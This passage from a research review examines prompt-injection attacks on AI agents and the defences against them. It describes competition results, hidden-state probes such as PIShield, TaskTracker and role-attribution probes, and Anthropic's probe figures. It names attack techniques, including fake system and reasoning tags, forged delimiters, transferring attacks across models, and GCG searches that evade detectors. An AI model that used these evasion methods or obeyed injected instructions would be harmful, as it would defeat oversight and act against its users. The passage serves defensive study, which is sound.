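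Unlike most automated searches, the human attackers often imitated the tags. One of the most common strategies was to put new instructions inside fake system tags, some in real chat-template formats. Variants of this worked on every model and in every scenario. Other participants put invented reasoning inside fake reasoning tags, or claimed a new session had started. The success rates don't show whether any of the typed markers became real control tokens on the companies' servers.

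Later models had the same weaknesses. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, fake reasoning had the highest average success rate of 27 strategies, at 4.3% of attempts, and fake delimiters did particularly well against GPT and Claude models. Most of the models had their reasoning turned off, so the fake reasoning result may not apply to models that reason before acting.

Attacks that beat strong models also tended to beat weak ones. The organisers replayed 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses would therefore do better to develop attacks on a strong one.

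Overall success rates in this competition were much lower than the 27.1% in the earlier one, but the difference doesn't measure how much models have improved, because the later figures count attempts instead of sessions and most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. Replaying the same attacks on different models gives a fairer comparison. In one such test, 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

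*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, states that the competition has since run repeatedly with new attempts on current models. It also describes a three-week public contest against agents in commercial software. Such a contest tests a model together with its other safeguards.

### Figures from the developers

Companies have begun to publish adaptive results too. VentureBeat reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, additional safeguards lowered the rate at which attacks succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without those safeguards. How secure a model appears can therefore depend on what the agent does.

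Adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) report on the system card Anthropic published in June 2026. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. It is unclear whether the 0.41% counts scenarios or attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, the attacker almost always failed. If it is the success rate per attempt, the attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in a scenario if attempts are independent, although differences in difficulty between scenarios would probably lower that.

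Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5, a model of the same class, had the lowest score so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that organised the competitions. In OpenAI's closest equivalent test, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. These rates depend on how good the attacker was, so they can't show which company's models are safer.

### What a higher cost is worth

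Defenders can reply that security usually means making attacks harder rather than impossible. Meta-SecAlign raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37, which understates the extra work because the median excludes failed searches. Someone attacking a real email assistant may have to send a new message for each attempt, usually can't see the agent's reasoning, and may alert the user or the company. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so the researchers regard their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that have to work in a single turn.

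Combining defences can make attacks harder still. With PIGuard added to Meta-SecAlign, the search succeeded 64% of the time instead of 96% and needed a median of 93 queries. But the agent completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, down from 73%. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks could also defeat combinations of detectors. They still call detectors "useful—but limited", because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

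A defence deserves less credit if an attacker can overcome it with a few days of computing. Breaking good encryption would take more computing power than anyone has, while the searches against Meta-SecAlign usually needed fewer than a hundred queries. An attacker can also do most of this work in private on an open-weight model, then use the finished attack on someone else's agent, whose owner would see only the last attempt.

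A low success rate also gives less protection when the attacker has many targets. If an email has a 0.5% chance of hijacking an assistant and the attacker sends it to 10,000 people who use one, the expected number of successes is 50, whether or not the attempts are independent. Filters that recognise the repeated email could reduce that number, which is one reason to combine a trained model with other safeguards.

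Better training might also strengthen these defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed in the same way, while generating new attacks throughout training made models robust, at least to the kinds of attack used. Unlike StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, OpenAI's IH-Challenge and GPT-Red generate attacks during training. Both appeared after the paper's original version, so the failures of the older defences don't show that the newer ones would fail as badly.

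## Detecting text that the model attributes to the wrong source

Most of the adaptive attacks that beat StruQ and SecAlign did not alter the tags, so the software still had a correct record that the text came from outside, even though the model obeyed it. Edelman and colleagues base a defence on that record. If the software can find out which role the model attributes to each passage, it can compare that role with the true one. When the model attributes part of a tool result to the user, that part is probably an impersonation.

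A detector of this kind only has to identify when the model treats a line of the stranger's email as the user's, so it doesn't have to determine whether a bank transfer is suspicious. The hard part is measuring which source the model attributes each piece of text to.

### Asking the model

Edelman and colleagues first had the user quote part of a tool result that the model had read and ask, "Did I send this to you?" Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B misattributed a passage only if it belonged to an injection that had fooled them, so their answers were a good measure of attribution.

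But questioning the model about every passage takes a lot of extra computation, and an attacker who expects the question can add text that influences the answer. The researchers' other method uses probes. The table shows how often each method flagged a tool result across 1,000 conversations per condition.

| Tool result | Gemma: asking | Gemma: probe | Qwen: asking | Qwen: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
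| Clean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Injection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Injection with text aimed at the question | 0% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

### Probes trained on random tokens

The probes read the attribution from the model's hidden states, as Ye and colleagues' role probes do, so there is no answer to manipulate. For token $i$, let $h_i$ be the hidden states from all layers joined into one long list. The probe estimates the probability that the token is not part of a tool result, and the highest value in the tool result becomes its score:

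$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad S = \max_i p_i$$

The software flags the tool result if $S$ exceeds a threshold. Using the maximum instead of an average prevents an attacker from hiding an injection in a long harmless document, but a single misjudged token can cause a false alarm.

Edelman and colleagues trained the probes on about 87,000 artificial conversations per run. Each conversation had the model's real control tokens and a plausible order of turns, but its messages consisted of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The tool names were also random, and the data contained no injections or meaningful sentences.

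The researchers were surprised that random content worked best and don't explain why. A likely reason is that the wording of a random message carries no information about who sent it. A probe that associated questions with users would flag any web page containing a question, but a probe trained on random messages has to rely on how the tags change the hidden states. It can still detect imitated style if style changes the hidden states in a similar way, as Ye and colleagues found.

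Ye and colleagues also put the same web text inside different tags so that the wording wouldn't reveal the role. But each of their training examples was essentially one message with one role. An injection makes the apparent role change in the middle of a message, and whole conversations give the probe many examples of one role following another. Edelman and colleagues credit training on whole conversations with turning an inconsistent research tool into a working detector. Their probes also had far more training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

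### How the probes compare with trained classifiers

The researchers compared their probes with three alternatives. The first followed Ye and colleagues' training method, and for each model the researchers chose the best of more than 100 versions. The other two were classifiers trained to distinguish injected tool results from clean ones. One learned only from injections with misleading content, and the other also learned from forged markers.

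The clean test data contained 2,156 agent runs and conversations. The attacks came from AgentDojo and the researchers' own test environment, and ranged from pure imitation of content to complete forged conversations. Edelman and colleagues ran every attack eight times and discarded those that never worked on the model, since a detector can safely miss an attack that fails.

At false positive rates below 1%, the new probes beat all three alternatives on both models. They detected more than 99% of the attacks at a threshold that produced no false positives. The classifier trained only on misleading content did worse than the one also trained on forged markers. Similarly, models fine-tuned against one type of attack stayed vulnerable to the other.

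The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers trained the classifiers on only 800 conversations, so more data might have narrowed the gap. They also built the classifiers themselves instead of running published detectors. The test produced no false alarms in 2,156 clean samples, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, or higher if real documents are harder than the test data.

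### What a false positive rate of 1% means

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an agent reads many more harmless documents than attacks. If a share $\pi$ of documents contain attacks, and the detector flags a share $t$ of the attacks and a share $f$ of the harmless documents, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 documents a day, ten of which contain attacks, and the detector catches 99% of attacks. With a false positive rate of 1%, it flags about 10 attacks and 100 harmless documents, so only about 9% of the flagged documents contain attacks. With a rate of 0.1%, it flags only about 10 harmless documents, and the share rises to about half.

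False alarms also accumulate within a task. If the errors are independent, an agent that reads 50 harmless documents has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm when the detector flags 1% of harmless documents, and a 5% chance when it flags 0.1%. If each alarm stops the agent, these are also the shares of such tasks that the detector interrupts.

For this reason, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) measures detectors by the share of attacks they catch at a false positive rate of 1%. Many other papers report the AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless document. A detector with a high AUC can still be useless. If 2% of harmless documents scored above every attack and the rest scored below, the AUC would be 0.98, but a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would catch no attacks.

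### Detecting instructions and changes of task

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reads hidden states, but it looks for instructions in text that should contain only data. It runs the text through Llama-3.1-8B and applies a linear classifier to the hidden state of the last token. The classifier was trained on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an added instruction. On average, it flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injections. The method failed on the version of Llama without instruction tuning, which suggests that the signal comes from learning to follow instructions.

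Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, look for a change in the model's task. Their detector, TaskTracker, records the hidden state of the last token after the model has read only the user's request, and again after it has also read the outside text:

$$\Delta = h(\text{request and outside text}) - h(\text{request})$$

A linear probe then classifies the difference. TaskTracker achieved an AUC of about 0.99 or more on six models, although its training data contained ordinary extra questions and no malicious instructions.

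Unlike role probes, both detectors can flag an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone, but legitimate instructions can also trigger them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They measured their low false positive rate on texts such as encyclopedia passages and stories, not on office email, where people constantly ask each other to do things. Abdelnabi and colleagues had Mixtral, an open-weight model, summarise 1,000 ordinary chat logs, which are full of requests. One version of their detector measures how far the task has shifted. Clean documents averaged 0.55 on this measure, the chat logs 1.15 and attacks 1.57. Firmly warning the model to ignore instructions in the logs lowered their average to 0.54.

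Role probes should handle ordinary office requests better, because an email can contain an instruction that the model doesn't attribute to the user. But a chat log or a tutorial on chat templates might cause a false alarm, since it contains text that looks like a user's message. Edelman and colleagues don't report a separate test on such documents.

### TaskTracker against human attackers

TaskTracker was one of the defences in LLMail-Inject, the email competition. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a commercial text classifier and a language model prompted to flag injections. Participants knew which defence they were facing and how it worked. The table gives results from the first phase. The success rates are for the level where attackers had to steal a figure in another email from an assistant running GPT-4o mini.

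| Detector | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Attacks caught on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99% |

The replay used every submission that had made the assistant call its email tool, with thresholds that gave no false alarms on a set of synthetic emails. TaskTracker caught 76% of these attacks, far below what its earlier AUC might suggest. Versions built on newer models caught 88% and 95%, though part of that improvement may be because participants hadn't designed their attacks against those versions. The judge caught nearly every attack on replay, but about a third of the teams still found one that it missed.

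Evading detection made the attacks weaker. Among submissions that a detector flagged, 19% made the assistant call the email tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. This is encouraging for defenders, because text that hides an instruction from a detector may also hide it from the model.

### Probes in Anthropic's products

Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes in many of its products. According to the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the probes check tool results for anything resembling an injected instruction before the model can respond to it. They are therefore closer to PIShield than to a method that detects mismatches between roles.

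Anthropic measured their effect with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives results for models using extended thinking.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded: no probes | With probes | Scenarios broken: no probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
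| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

On three of the four models, the probes prevented about 70% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. On Mythos 5 they made little difference, and the increase in broken scenarios is probably due to chance. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 helped more than adding probes to either model. When agents operated a graphical interface, the probes helped Opus 4.8 less, lowering the attack success rate from 7.14% to 5.11%.

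The rates of 0.41% and 2.09% that Digital Applied reported in June for models of the same two classes match the per-attempt rates with probes enabled. The attacker broke 28% of the scenarios on Mythos 5, compared with the 56% expected if attempts were independent.

Anthropic's strongest protection, called auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past checks on both incoming text and outgoing actions. In 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, auto mode lowered the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08% on Opus 4.8 and from 3.7% to zero on Opus 5. The test doesn't separate the effect of the probes from that of the classifier. The published results also don't show how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work.

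### Attackers who optimise against the detector

An attacker with access to the model and the detector can search for text that fools both. The search minimises a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detector}}$$

The first term is small when the model does what the attacker wants, the second is small when the detector finds nothing, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

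Zou and colleagues ran such a search against PIShield, which still missed at most 2% of injections on each of four datasets. They suggest that the two goals conflict, because text that makes the model follow an instruction also makes the instruction easier to detect. That may be true, but a weak search could also explain the result, since they ran GCG for only 100 steps with a single value of $\lambda$.

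Task-drift probes did worse in an independent test. Abdelnabi and colleagues had tried only two handwritten evasions, and neither worked. *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* (Rahman and Alouani, 2026) used GCG to find universal suffixes, which work when added to many different injections. On Phi-3 3.8B and Llama-3 8B, these suffixes let injections evade several task-drift probes at once.

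Bailey and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in probes that detect harmful content. Their attacks often lowered the share of harmful cases the probes caught from 100% to zero, while the model still complied 90% of the time. Retraining the probe on the successful attacks didn't help, since the attacker found new ones in each of more than 70 rounds. However, the strongest attacks inserted arbitrary vectors into the input, which someone who only writes an email can't do. Attacks made of ordinary tokens were less effective at evading the probes. On the harder task of writing database code, the model's code was incorrect more often when the attack hid it from a probe.

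Nobody seems to have run such a search against Edelman and colleagues' role probes, which date from October 2026. The probes' robustness depends on whether a model can treat text as the user's without the probe detecting it. Bailey and colleagues found that many different internal states can produce the same behaviour, which suggests that the model's attribution may not lie entirely in the directions that the probe reads. An attacker might then evade the probe without undoing the impersonation. Mogford's experiments on Ye and colleagues' probes, described earlier, also suggest this. The 99% detection rate therefore applies to attackers who don't know about the probe or can't test against it.

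*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) objects more generally to detectors that inspect incoming text, because the attacker controls that text and can reword it until it passes without changing its goal. The paper proposes checking whether each set of tool calls follows from the user's task, which the attacker can't rewrite.

### Attacks without a mismatch

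Role probes can't detect an injection that works without impersonating a trusted source. One successful email in LLMail-Inject was a casual note from "Nate", who asked a friend to send a confirmation quickly because the boss was angry, and offered pizza and beer in return. It had no markers and didn't claim to come from the assistant's user. If a model correctly recognizes such a note as part of an email and complies anyway, the perceived role matches the true one, so the probe won't flag it.

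The comparison also fails when the software has recorded the wrong role. If a coding agent passes a stranger's instructions to a subagent as a user message, both the model and the software attribute the instructions to the user.

Finally, the probe requires access to the model's hidden states. Zou and colleagues suggest using a small open model as a stand-in when the main model is closed. This makes sense for a detector that looks for instructions, but less so for a role probe, because models differ in what fools them. In Edelman and colleagues' tests, many more of the attacks based only on content worked on Qwen than on Gemma, so a probe on one model could miss text that fools the other. Customers of a hosted model therefore depend on the company that runs it to add the probe.
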